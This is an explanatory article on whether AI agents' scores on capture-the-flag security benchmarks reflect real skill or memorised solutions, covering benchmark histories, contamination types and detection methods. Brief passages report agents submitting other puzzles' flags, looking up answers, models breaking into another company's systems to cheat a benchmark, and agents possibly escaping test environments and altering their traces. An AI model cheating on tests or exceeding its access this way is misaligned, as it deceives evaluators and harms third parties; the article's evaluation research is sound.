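# Can AI agents solve security challenges that were not in their training data?

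## What is a security challenge, and why does it matter whether a model has seen it?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer-security puzzle. Its author hides a short string of text, called the flag, in a program, file or server, and a player solves it by recovering and submitting the flag. The format dates from 1993, when the hacker conference DEF CON held the first contest, and universities, companies and governments now run new ones every year. Since about 2023, researchers have also given the puzzles to AI systems. AI developers and government institutes have relied on these tests to judge how much a model could help an attacker, because a flag is easy to check and recovering one usually takes several steps of security work.

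Most of the puzzles in public tests come from past competitions, though, and people have since posted the solutions on the web, where language models get much of their training text. A model that produces the right flag may have worked it out, or it may be reproducing a solution from its training data.

### From files to flag

Suppose a competition includes a challenge called "The Forgetful Baker". Players download two files, one containing a line of gibberish and the other containing the short program that produced it. The program looks up the day of the month and shifts every character of the message that many places along the computer's character table. Players learn from the description only that the baker locked up a recipe and can't remember when.

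A player who reads the program sees the flaw. No month has more than 31 days, so the program could have locked the message in at most 31 ways, and a few lines of code can undo each of them in turn. Thirty of the results are gibberish, and the other is flag{count_the_days}, which the player enters on the competition's website to get the points.

Real challenges differ mainly in how well the author has hidden the flaw and how many flaws the player has to combine. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses as its worked example a puzzle from a Hong Kong competition, in which a website asks for one-time passwords at login. Players get the site's source code. One file reveals a username and password, another contains a mistake in how the site checks the one-time codes, and players need both to reach the flag. The real flag is on a live server and the downloaded copy contains only a dummy,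 so players have to carry out the attack as well as understand it.

Organisers usually sort challenges into five main categories, with a "miscellaneous" pile for the rest:

- **Web**: the player attacks a website, for instance by typing something into a form that the site's database treats as a command.
- **Cryptography**: the player recovers a message or a key by exploiting a mistake in how someone used encryption. The baker belongs here.
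- **Reverse engineering**: the player gets a finished program without its source code and works out what it does.
- **Binary exploitation**, which players call "pwn": the player feeds a running program input that its author never planned for, until the program gives up control.
- **Forensics**: the player digs through a disk image, a recording of network traffic or a damaged file for something hidden or deleted.

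### Agents, harnesses and scoring

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps towards a goal. The software that lets it do this is called the harness. The harness gives the model the challenge description, runs each of the model's commands in a container (a sealed-off virtual computer), and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model submits a flag or uses up its budget. The harness described in *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) lets the model run a command, create a file, turn a compiled program back into something readable, check a flag, or give up.

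*Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, shows an agent's full run on a forensics puzzle. The agent gets a compressed disk image and the name of the file that contains the flag. It uses five commands to unpack the image, try to install a forensics toolkit that is already there, list the disk's partitions, search one of them for the file name and print the file. It then submits what it finds.

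A program scores the run by comparing the submitted string with the stored one, recording 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The scorer that Zhang and colleagues built also records a success when the flag appears in the output of a command, even if the agent never submits it. Zhang and colleagues also add intermediate questions to each puzzle, such as which file contains the flaw, and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) presents a benchmark, DeepRed, that gives partial credit. But the main result reported is usually the number of flags found, so an agent that tried all 31 days on the baker's message would get the same score as one that typed flag{count_the_days} as its first move.

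### How the answers get out

Players keep their solutions to themselves while a competition is running. Once it ends, many post write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge, often including their code and the flag they got. Organisers often release the puzzles and official solutions too. AI developers gather web text with crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy what they find. Crawlers can copy a write-up on a blog or on the code-sharing site GitHub as easily as any other page.

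Whether a model could have trained on a challenge depends first on the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer says no data entered its training. For the models they tested in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found stated cutoffs ranging from August 2023 (Claude 3 Opus) to April 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They found no public cutoff date for one model, Mixtral.

Benchmark makers have good reasons to prefer challenges with public solutions. Many old challenges no longer run, and a working solution is the easiest proof that one can still be solved. When choosing competitions, Zhang and colleagues scored them partly on whether write-ups existed and how detailed they were. They then added a solution script to each challenge and put all their code and data online. Shao and colleagues store every challenge's flag in a file in their public database. Their harness hides the flag from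 the model during a test, but a crawler may have copied the database before then. Testing also adds to the public solutions. Stanford AIMS's entry *NYU CTF Bench*, in a database of AI evaluations, draws on 15 leaderboard submissions with released traces, which are full records of what each agent did and saw. A trace that ends in a correct flag shows how to solve the challenge, much as a write-up does.

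### Three public benchmarks

Much of the research on this question uses the same three collections of challenges. The category counts below come from the papers that introduced these collections, and the last row shows the best result in those papers for an agent without intermediate questions to guide it.

| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 100 | 200 | 40 |
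| Source | picoCTF | CSAW, 2017 to 2023 | HackTheBox (17), SekaiCTF (12), Glacier (9), HKCert (2) |
| Audience | High-school students | University students | Professionals |
| Cryptography | 19 | 52 | 16 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Web | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Forensics | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| General or miscellaneous | 33 | 24 | 4 |
| Best first result | GPT-4, 40 solved | GPT-4, about 10 solved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8 solved (best of three attempts) |

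InterCode-CTF is the easiest. Two of its authors put it together in six hours by solving puzzles on the picoCTF website and rebuilding each one in a container, and a puzzle took them 3.5 minutes on average. NYU CTF Bench draws on CSAW, New York University's annual competition. Shao and colleagues started from a pool of 568 challenges and kept the 200 that they had checked by hand. (Their paper gives GPT-4's results as percentages for each category; these work out to 10 challenges in all, with up to five tries at each.)

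Cybench is the smallest and has the widest range of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They deliberately chose recent competitions, and nearly half the puzzles came out after December 2023. That is later than the stated cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet (and Mixtral, which had no stated cutoff). This was a sensible precaution in 2024, but it doesn't help when testing models with cutoffs in 2025 or 2026.

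The first results are out of date, and some were poor measurements even when they were new. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) returned to InterCode-CTF and dropped 15 puzzles that no longer worked or that its agent could not attempt. The agent solved 81 of the remaining 85. Most of the gain over earlier results came from the harness. GPT-4o solved 26 with ten steps and a single attempt, and 79 with more steps, more tools, a prompt to reason before each command, a planning step and five attempts.

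In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it tested the model on 35 of Cybench's puzzles and that the model solved every one in all ten trials. Anthropic judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models. Stanford AIMS still lists NYU CTF Bench as unsaturated, but that listing is based on only 15 submissions and may reflect which agents people entered.

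### One flag, several explanations

Say an agent submits flag{count_the_days} and the scorer records a 1. At least five different things could have happened.

1. **Skill.** The agent read the program, noticed that there were only 31 possibilities and wrote code to try them.
2. **A remembered method.** The training data contained a write-up of this puzzle, or of a dozen puzzles much like it, and the agent began trying shifts without needing to understand the program.
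3. **A remembered flag.** The string itself was in the training data and the agent reproduced it.
4. **A lookup during the test.** The agent searched the web for the puzzle's title, or came across the answer in a file that the evaluators had left on the machine.
5. **A guess.** Flags are often puns on the solution, and an agent with enough tries may hit on one.

Evaluators call it contamination when information about a test's answers reaches the model by some route other than the ability being tested. Remembering a flag or looking up the answer clearly counts. Remembering a method is harder to classify, because much of a human hacker's expertise also consists of methods learned from other people's write-ups. It depends on how close the remembered case is to the new one. A model that has learned to count the possible keys before doing anything else has learned something much more useful than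 one that has only learned that the baker's puzzle has 31 keys.

These explanations are hard to separate after the fact. Turtayev and colleagues grew suspicious of their own results when one of their agents, after getting stuck, submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles. In another run, an agent visited a web address from a different puzzle and got that puzzle's flag. So they told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. They attributed seven of those to easy puzzles, since the agent needed only one or two turns. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but they couldn't confirm it.

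Nine is far below 81, so flags recalled on request probably explain little of the high score. But the experiment could overstate the role of memory, because an agent told not to solve a puzzle may solve it anyway, or understate it, because an agent that fails to recite a flag may still know the method.

Scores by year can mislead too. Shao and colleagues compared their models with human teams at CSAW, where Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the human median of 1,321, but zero in both rounds of 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 competition came after the model's training cutoff, which strongly suggests that memory helped it in 2022. But in the same comparison, GPT-4 scored zero in both rounds of 2022 and 300 points in the 2023 qualifier. A single hard puzzle is worth up to 500 points, so Claude's 1,500 could come from as few as three puzzles. Shao and colleagues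 attribute the results to task complexity, uneven difficulty and randomness in the models' output. There are too few puzzles to tell which explanation is right.

Models sometimes look up answers, either by accident or on purpose. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a case in which models broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

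### What rides on the answer

Developers base decisions on cyber tests. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the company's earlier assessments had relied on CTF-style challenges. For such decisions, developers need to know what a model would do against a system that matters, such as a hospital's network, where there is no published answer to remember. If a model got its score by remembering flags, the score is not evidence of how it would perform there.

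Remembered methods can be useful in real attacks, because many systems run old software with publicly known flaws. *FrontierCyber*, from the testing company Irregular, argues that a task with a public solution can still measure real offensive work, since the model may have to build the system, reach the faulty code and adapt the attack to its surroundings. But such a task can't measure whether the model would have found the flaw before anyone disclosed it. A model that can exploit only known flaws threatens organisations that are slow to install updates, while one that can find new flaws also threatens those that update promptly.

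The same doubt applies to forecasts. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses pass rates to estimate how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate covers only tasks similar to those in AISI's own suite. If a model had passed some of the tasks behind an estimate like this by remembering their solutions, the estimate would be too high for new tasks, even ones that seem similar.

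Dismissing a high score as memorisation can also lead people to underestimate a model. Researchers made a similar mistake before Turtayev and colleagues reran InterCode-CTF, when they took low scores as a sign that models were poor hackers, although much of the limit came from the harness. Public tests now offer little help in deciding how far to trust a high score. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that one security company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through a mix of extra training and human expertise. It also reports that policymakers lack a clear way to predict what the newest models can do.

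## What grounds are there for saying a challenge is outside the training data?

Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so testers usually can't check whether it includes a particular challenge and have to argue from the challenge's history instead. Four arguments are common: that the author wrote the challenge after the model's training cutoff, that nobody ever published it, that it is public but too obscure for anyone to have written it up, and that an expert created it for the test. Testers often combine these arguments, but each needs different evidence and can fail in different ways.

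### Written after the cutoff

A model can't have trained on a challenge that didn't exist when it was trained. To use this argument, a tester needs to know when the challenge first reached anyone besides its author and when the last data went into the model. Competitions announce their dates, but the tester has to rely on the developer's statement for the model's date.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers state a cutoff so that users know when answers become unreliable. It isn't a guarantee that nothing later got in. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Developers then train the model further on example answers, human ratings and practice tasks, some of which may be newer. GPT-4o, for instance, had a stated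 cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it in a prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date for a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in the middle of that month. (They add that it could have guessed, since people were already discussing the visit in October.)

A company can also publish conflicting dates for the same model. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for developers, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff", the date its training data ends. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are August 2025 and January 2026. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for the public, gives August 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. A tester who read only the help page would count a November 2025 competition as unseen, even though its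 write-ups may well be in the training data.

Testing a model's knowledge of dated events can't establish exactly when its training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses such tests to estimate a cutoff from where the answers get worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it estimated September 2023, while the declared cutoff was July 2024 and the model's self-reported cutoff was September 2021. The decline shows when a model's knowledge becomes sparser, but the training data could still include a few write-ups from the following months.

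Later training is a particular worry for hacking tests. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), some researchers now train hacking agents mainly on CTF write-ups, and an agent trained and tested on puzzles from the same competitions may do better just because it knows the format. Test questions can also enter the training data at this stage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish it. They found at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in the data for reinforcement learning, a late stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. The Olmo team was reporting ZebraLogic scores and had screened its data for test questions, but the screening missed these. The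 team has since fixed the mistake.

The model's release date is a firmer limit. Companies rarely change a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after releasing it under a version name, so a challenge that first appeared after the release can't have been in its training data. But a benchmark's challenges are soon older than the newest models, as happened with Cybench. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 cryptography challenges, 137 of them taken from 2023 or later to reduce the risk of contamination. The paper's tests included Claude Sonnet 4, which has a training data cutoff of March 2025, according to Anthropic. Only 22 of the challenges date from 2025, so at least 128 are older than the cutoff.

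### Never published

To show that a challenge is private, a tester needs a record of everyone who has had it, where they kept it and which models they have run it on. Running it on a commercial model is itself a risk, because the tester has to send the description and often the files to the developer's servers, and an agent sends more with every step.

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, calls tasks it has exposed in this way "semi-private". According to its *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation requires developers to sign agreements not to keep the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked, though the gap can also shrink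 because models have become good at both. The foundation uses a separate set, which very few people can access, to decide its competition.

Testers can't always get a no-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can for now use Fable 5.2 without retention. Storing a prompt doesn't mean training on it, but a tester without a no-retention agreement is trusting the company not to train on the prompts it stores.

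People also leak challenges. Wang and colleagues included 30 proof problems from a university's cryptography assignments and exams, and they describe these problems as never publicly released online. But the students had seen them, and any student could have posted one or pasted it into a chatbot. Wang and colleagues then released the whole benchmark, including these problems, so their description was fair for the models they tested but won't be for models trained since.

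### Public but obscure

People often argue informally that a challenge is outside the training data. In one forum thread, a user reported that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had taken about seven minutes to solve a hard puzzle in which seven mathematical functions encode internet addresses. Someone asked whether the agent might have looked up a posted solution. The user thought this "possible but unlikely", because the puzzle came from an unindexed site and the agent had often searched without success when it tried other puzzles there.

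Both reasons are some evidence, mainly that the agent did not look up the answer that day. They are weaker evidence that the answer was absent from the training data, because a crawler may have copied a page years ago that has since vanished. They are weaker still for any model trained after the thread, in which the user linked to the puzzle and posted the full solution.

A tester who wants to rely on obscurity should at least search properly. That means looking for the following:

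- **The names.** The tester should search for the challenge's title, the competition and year, and the author's online name, in more than one search engine. CTFtime, a site that lists competitions and collects links to write-ups, needs a search of its own.
- **The contents.** The flag in quotation marks may turn up a page that never mentions the title. So may an odd variable name, an error message or a long number from the challenge's files.
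- **Code repositories.** Organisers may release a whole year's challenges at once, and players keep folders of solution scripts with names like "crypto2". General search engines often miss these, so the tester should use the search tools on GitHub and similar sites.
- **Mirrors.** Web archives hold copies of dead blogs and old competition sites, and practice sites host old challenges. AI benchmarks belong here too, along with the traces that testers release.
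- **Translations.** Players write in many languages. A translated title may look nothing like the original, but the flag and the code usually stay the same.
- **Reused versions.** An author may bring a puzzle back at another event with a new name and a new flag. To find it, someone who understands the solution has to search for the flaw and the technique.

The tester should also note the date of the search, because solutions may be published later. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that many of their challenges had no official solution online, so they wrote solutions and published them.

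When a search finds no write-up of a challenge, the chance that one exists anyway depends on how likely a write-up seemed beforehand and how often the search finds those that exist. Suppose the tester thought there was a 60% chance that a write-up existed, and that the search would find an existing one 80% of the time. Out of 100 such challenges, 60 would have write-ups, of which the search would miss 12, and 40 would have none. The search would therefore find nothing for 52 challenges, and 12 of those, or 23%, would have a write-up. If the search found only 40% of existing write-ups, it would miss 36, and the chance would be 36 in 76, or 47%.

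Those numbers are made up, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the quality of the search, which testers rarely know. If each of a benchmark's 20 challenges has a 23% chance of having a write-up that nobody found, the tester should expect four or five challenges to have one. The chance that the model remembers a solution is lower than the chance that one exists, because not every write-up gets into training data, and a model is less likely to remember a text that appears there once than one that appears hundreds of times.

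Even with access to the training data, researchers find more relevant text when they search more thoroughly. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for equivalents of programming problems from the contest site CodeForces, counting any text that posed the same task or supplied the key idea. They found equivalents for 28.4% of the problems when they checked only the closest match for each, and for 75.9% when they checked the hundred closest matches in each of several data sets. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, along with all the data from later stages.

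A web search doesn't cover everything that AI companies can read, because search engines don't list all of it. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes an experiment at the internet company Cloudflare. The researchers set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and told crawlers to stay away. Perplexity, an AI search service, still described the sites' contents when asked about them. It seems to have fetched the pages in response to the questions, so the experiment isn't evidence that the pages got into anyone's training data. To collect an unlisted page for training, a crawler would first have to find its address, perhaps through a link on a competition site.

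Lookup tools for crawled data can mislead too. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies much of the web, and AI companies train on its copies. It has a public tool for checking whether it holds a copy of a web address. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the journalist Alex Reisner found more than 1,000 domains for which the tool wrongly showed "no captures" in several crawls. Common Crawl replies that it designed the tool for efficient searching, not to confirm what it has removed. Most of these domains belong to publishers that had sent Common Crawl legal requests, so this error probably doesn't affect a hobbyist's hacking blog.

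Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters that a solution is online by comparing 85 challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that didn't. All 17 models did worse on the challenges with official solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40 of the 85 (47%) and 44 of the 65 (68%). Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination hasn't meaningfully inflated the scores. Even the best model failed on more than half of the challenges with official solutions, so it's unlikely that the models were just reciting those solutions. But those challenges may have been harder, which could hide some benefit from memorization, and players may have posted their own solutions to the other 65.

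### Newly written for the test

A tester may also commission original challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set called Atomic Tasks, which experts wrote to avoid overlap with public challenge collections. The company argues that this makes models less able to rely on memorised patterns. It probably does, but how much depends on where the experts got their ideas. A tester who wants to show that a challenge is original needs the author's notes on its sources, and ideally a second expert who has searched for similar challenges.

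Some questions presented as new are reworded versions of existing ones. Wang and colleagues took 135 multiple-choice questions from exams and practice sites, reworded them all and changed the numbers in some. They then searched the web for each question and scored, from 0 to 1, its overlap in five-word sequences with the closest of the top ten results. The median score was zero, and only 12 questions scored above 0.3. One would expect such low scores after rewording, whether or not a model had seen the originals.

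Developers' filters also tend to miss equivalent problems that are worded differently, because most of them look for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several standard filters on the equivalents of CodeForces problems they had found in Olmo 3's data. The best filter removed 6.5% of these equivalents, and all the filters together removed about 11%.

A challenge that is absent from the training data may still be easy for a model that trained on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, or on reworded versions of that half. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both the trained half and the unseen half. They rose by 10 to 11 points even when reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate the researchers estimate for real training data. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo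 3 was already scoring close to chance on it, so it was a poor test of whether the skill carried over. The study used language puzzles and a fairly small model, so the effect on hacking challenges could be larger or smaller.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about their own benchmark, even though every task follows a different rule and the official scores come from private tasks. They think current models reason well only on subjects they learned enough about in training, and that this creates new forms of contamination.

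### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort these problems by the precaution that each one gets past. They ask whether the information reaches the model in training or during the test. If it arrives in training, it can concern the test item itself, the material behind it, a later event that revealed the answer, or the general pattern. That gives five types:

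- **Direct**: the challenge or its answer was in the training data, in any wording or language.
- **Derivative**: the author kept the challenge private, but the published material behind it was in the training data. An example is a private puzzle based on a flaw that its discoverer had described in a blog post.
- **Temporal**: the answer became public after the author wrote the challenge and before the training cutoff. Suppose a private test asks agents to find an unreported flaw in a real program. If the program's maker announces the flaw six months later, models trained after that may already know the answer.
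- **Distributional**: the challenge is new, but it follows a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- **Acquired**: the agent gets the answer during the test, from a leftover file, from the web or by breaking out of the test environment.

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the challenge private would have prevented it, and derivative if not. A player's write-up therefore counts as direct contamination, even though it appears after the challenge, because the player could not have written it if the challenge had stayed private.

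One proposed check for distributional contamination is for testers to choose a set of changes before scoring, such as new names and numbers, and then report results on both the original and changed versions. Acquired contamination depends on the particular run. A benchmark's creator can't promise that nobody will ever run it with web access, so whoever publishes a score has to report how they ran the test.

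Angulo and colleagues mainly claim that keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. This is logically correct, but it doesn't establish how much the other types raise scores, which may be very little for many private tests. They also list cybersecurity among the fields where derivative contamination is endemic, because experts have to document the facts publicly before anyone can build a test on them. That applies to tests based on real vulnerabilities, but CTF authors can also invent a flaw, as one did for the baker puzzle.

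The four arguments deal with different types:

| Argument | Closes, if the evidence is good | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written after the cutoff | Direct, temporal | Derivative, distributional, acquired |
| Never published | Direct | Derivative, temporal, distributional, acquired |
| Public but obscure | None | All five, though direct is less likely |
| Newly written for the test | Derivative, if the author used no published source | Direct (unless the challenge is also private or later than the cutoff), temporal, distributional, acquired |

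Even if a challenge is private, original and written after the training cutoff, the tester still has to consider whether its pattern is familiar from the training data and whether the agent could have found the answer during the run.

### What evaluators report

Angulo and colleagues also checked how often published scores come with this information. They started with 41 documents: developers' system cards (reports on new models), benchmark papers and reports by outside evaluators. They excluded three, leaving 38. Two people who hadn't helped design the study read each document, took the first capability score in the text, and recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or left out each kind of control for that score.

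Only two of the 38 documents (5%), both benchmark papers, fully reported controls on direct contamination. Another six mentioned the subject without enough detail. No document fully reported controls on derivative contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination.

These figures probably understate how much checking developers do. A system card can cover dozens of tests, and careful checks described for the second one would not be counted. The 5% is better read as the share of scores reported with the information a reader would need.

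The two readers also disagreed a lot. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On 29 documents, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight things the readers recorded, with a median of 0.21. When one reader went through five documents again, the two sets of answers agreed at 0.84.

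Some of the low kappa values overstate how much the readers disagreed. For derivative contamination, kappa was zero even though the readers gave the same answer for 79% of documents. That answer was nearly always "absent", and kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every answer is the same. For acquired contamination, the readers did disagree on almost half of the documents, often because they couldn't agree on whether the type applied at all. Depending on how those disagreements are settled, the share of documents that fully reported controls on it ranges from 0% to 45%. The finding that hardly any documents report on derivative contamination is much more secure.

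### Filling in the form

As a remedy, Angulo and colleagues propose publishing every score with a four-field form. One field gives results for separate groups of test items, such as easy and hard challenges. Another gives the harness and the elicitation budget, meaning the attempts, tokens, money and tools the agent was allowed. A third marks each of the five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The last records whether anyone has published a procedure for generating fresh items.

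"Unknown" is a valid entry because often nobody outside the developer can know whether a challenge was in the training data. According to *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark that uses live competitions, researchers have few ways to get definitive evidence on whether even the old challenges in *NYU CTF Bench* leaked. If testers had to answer yes or no, an honest one would look worse than one who guessed. Unlike a blank, "unknown" also shows that the tester considered the question. Angulo and colleagues ask for the reason an entry is unknown: nobody outside could check, the tester could have checked but didn't, or someone knows and won't disclose it.

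Someone can still write "controlled" on the form without good grounds. Angulo and colleagues supply a program that flags weak entries, but it can't verify whether an entry is true. They wrote some of the form's rules after seeing where the two readers disagreed and haven't tested those rules yet.

Here is how the form might look for two imaginary tests. In the first, a student club published a challenge called "The Forgetful Baker" for a competition in 2018. A tester searches thoroughly, finds no write-up, and gives the challenge to an agent with web access. In the second, a tester writes a private challenge in November 2026, based on a flaw in mail-server software that the software's maker announced and fixed in 2024. The tester writes new code containing the same flaw, gets a no-retention agreement from the AI developer, and runs the agent without web access.

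| Field | The 2018 puzzle | The 2026 private challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Results by group | None: only one challenge | None: only one challenge |
| Elicitation budget | Named harness and version; five attempts, any success counts; 2 million tokens each | Named harness and version; one attempt; 2 million tokens |
| Direct | Unknown: nobody outside could check | Controlled |
| Derivative | Unknown: not checked | Not controlled |
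| Temporal | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Distributional | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Acquired | Not controlled | Unknown: not checked |
| Fresh items | No procedure published | No procedure published |

For the 2018 puzzle, finding nothing in the search doesn't justify entering "controlled" under direct contamination, because the club put the files online and the tester can't know whether the developer filtered them out. The search belongs in the notes, with its date and the places it covered. The entry for derivative contamination is easier to improve, since the tester could ask the club whether the puzzle came from a textbook.

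Temporal contamination doesn't apply to either test, because each answer was fixed when the challenge was written and no later event could reveal it. A later write-up would count as direct contamination. Distributional contamination remains possible in both, because shifted alphabets are among the oldest puzzles in cryptography and mail servers have had many similar flaws. The tester could check for it by making altered versions and comparing the results, but a comparison based on one challenge would be weak evidence.

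In this example, the private test gets only "unknown" for acquired contamination. The tester cut off web access, cleaned the machine and read the trace, but nobody watched from outside for signs that the agent got out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues also require that check, because an agent that escaped could have altered its own trace.

Because the way into the private challenge is derivative, the test is poor evidence that the agent can find unreported flaws, however carefully the tester guarded the files. This does little to weaken a claim that the agent can attack mail servers that nobody has updated since 2024.

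## Can a model be tested for having seen a challenge?

Outside testers can't search most models' training data for a challenge, but they can test the model itself. A model that trained on a text many times may recite it or assign unusually high probabilities to its wording. Researchers proposed most of the detection methods between 2020 and 2024. The methods differ mainly in whether the tester needs the training data, the model's probabilities for each word, or only a chat window.

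Tests of these methods from 2025 and 2026 are mostly discouraging. A positive result can be close to proof that a model has seen a challenge, as when it recites a long random flag, but a negative result is usually very weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Searching the training data

The oldest approach is to search the training data for the test. A developer cuts each test item into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and checks whether any of them occur in the training text. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, and later used matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. This kind of search can find a copied challenge description even if it occurs only once. Outsiders can run one only for the few models with public training data, such as Olmo 3.

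Text matching fails when someone retells a solution in different words. A player might write of the baker puzzle, "The key is just the day of the month, so I tried them all." That reveals the solution without sharing 13 consecutive words with the puzzle's description. For the same reason, the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed most equivalents of CodeForces problems. A reconstruction of Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1% of those equivalents. All the filters together removed 0.57% of the equivalents of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

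Searching by meaning works better. Spiesberger and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. They then had a language model judge the closest pairs. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs the researchers had labelled as equivalent, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem only contained the other. A search for write-ups of similar hacking puzzles would probably involve many such partial matches.

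Outsiders can search the web as a substitute for a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and reported a contamination rate of 13.8% overall and as high as 66.7% in philosophy. The sample averages nine questions per subject, so the philosophy figure may represent only six questions out of nine. A web match also doesn't show that a model trained on the page.

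### Asking the model

**Canary strings.** A benchmark's author can put the same unique random string, called a canary, in every file. Developers can then filter any document containing it out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether they did by asking the model to recite it. The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a base version of GPT-4 could reproduce it. The GPT-4 model also recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested.

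The recalled code is better evidence than the canary, because a model could have learned the canary from a web page that discusses it without training on the benchmark's files. The opposite error, missing a model that has seen a solution, is more likely with hacking puzzles, because a player who writes up a challenge has no reason to copy the canary into the blog post. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), describes one security benchmark that includes canary strings. Those strings could reveal that a model trained on the benchmark's own files, but not that it trained on other people's solutions.

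In a completion test, the tester shows the model the first half of a challenge description and asks for the rest, or hides one part and asks the model to fill it in. A long, exact continuation with odd details is strong evidence that the model has seen the challenge, but accepting looser matches produces false alarms. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a version in which the model guesses a hidden wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Models guessed some of the hidden answers even for newly written questions, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern.

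Completion tests also miss text that a model learned in another language. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained models on translated benchmarks. These models reproduced the original wording less accurately than models not trained on the benchmarks at all. A model could therefore have learned a solution from a Korean blog and still fail to complete the challenge's English description.

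**Flag recall.** A tester can give the model a hacking puzzle's description, but no files, tools or web access, and ask for the flag. A correct answer is stronger evidence that the model has seen the puzzle if the flag is hard to guess from the description.

Suppose the flag is 16 random hexadecimal characters, meaning digits from 0 to 9 and letters from a to f. There are 16 choices for each character, so there are 16^16 = 2^64 possible flags, or about 18 quintillion. A model that made a million guesses would have a chance of one in 18 trillion. If it produces the flag without touching the target, it must have been exposed to it, and with no web access the training data is the likely source. (The description also mustn't contain enough for the model to calculate the flag. Some cryptography puzzles print the whole encrypted message there.)

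A flag made of readable words is much weaker evidence that the model has seen the challenge. For flag{count_the_days}, suppose the title and description narrow the first word to 20 candidates and the last word to 20, and that "the" is obvious. That leaves 400 possible flags. A model that made five different guesses on each of 100 such challenges would get one or two flags right by luck, and it would guess part of a flag more often.

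Turtayev and colleagues tried an early version of this probe in 2024, but their agent had 12 turns on each puzzle and could have solved the easy ones. In *Reveree* (2026), Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues removed that possibility by giving models only the puzzle descriptions. They used 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, 27 from InterCode-CTF (which takes its puzzles from picoCTF) and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. They also counted partial matches, in which the answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag.

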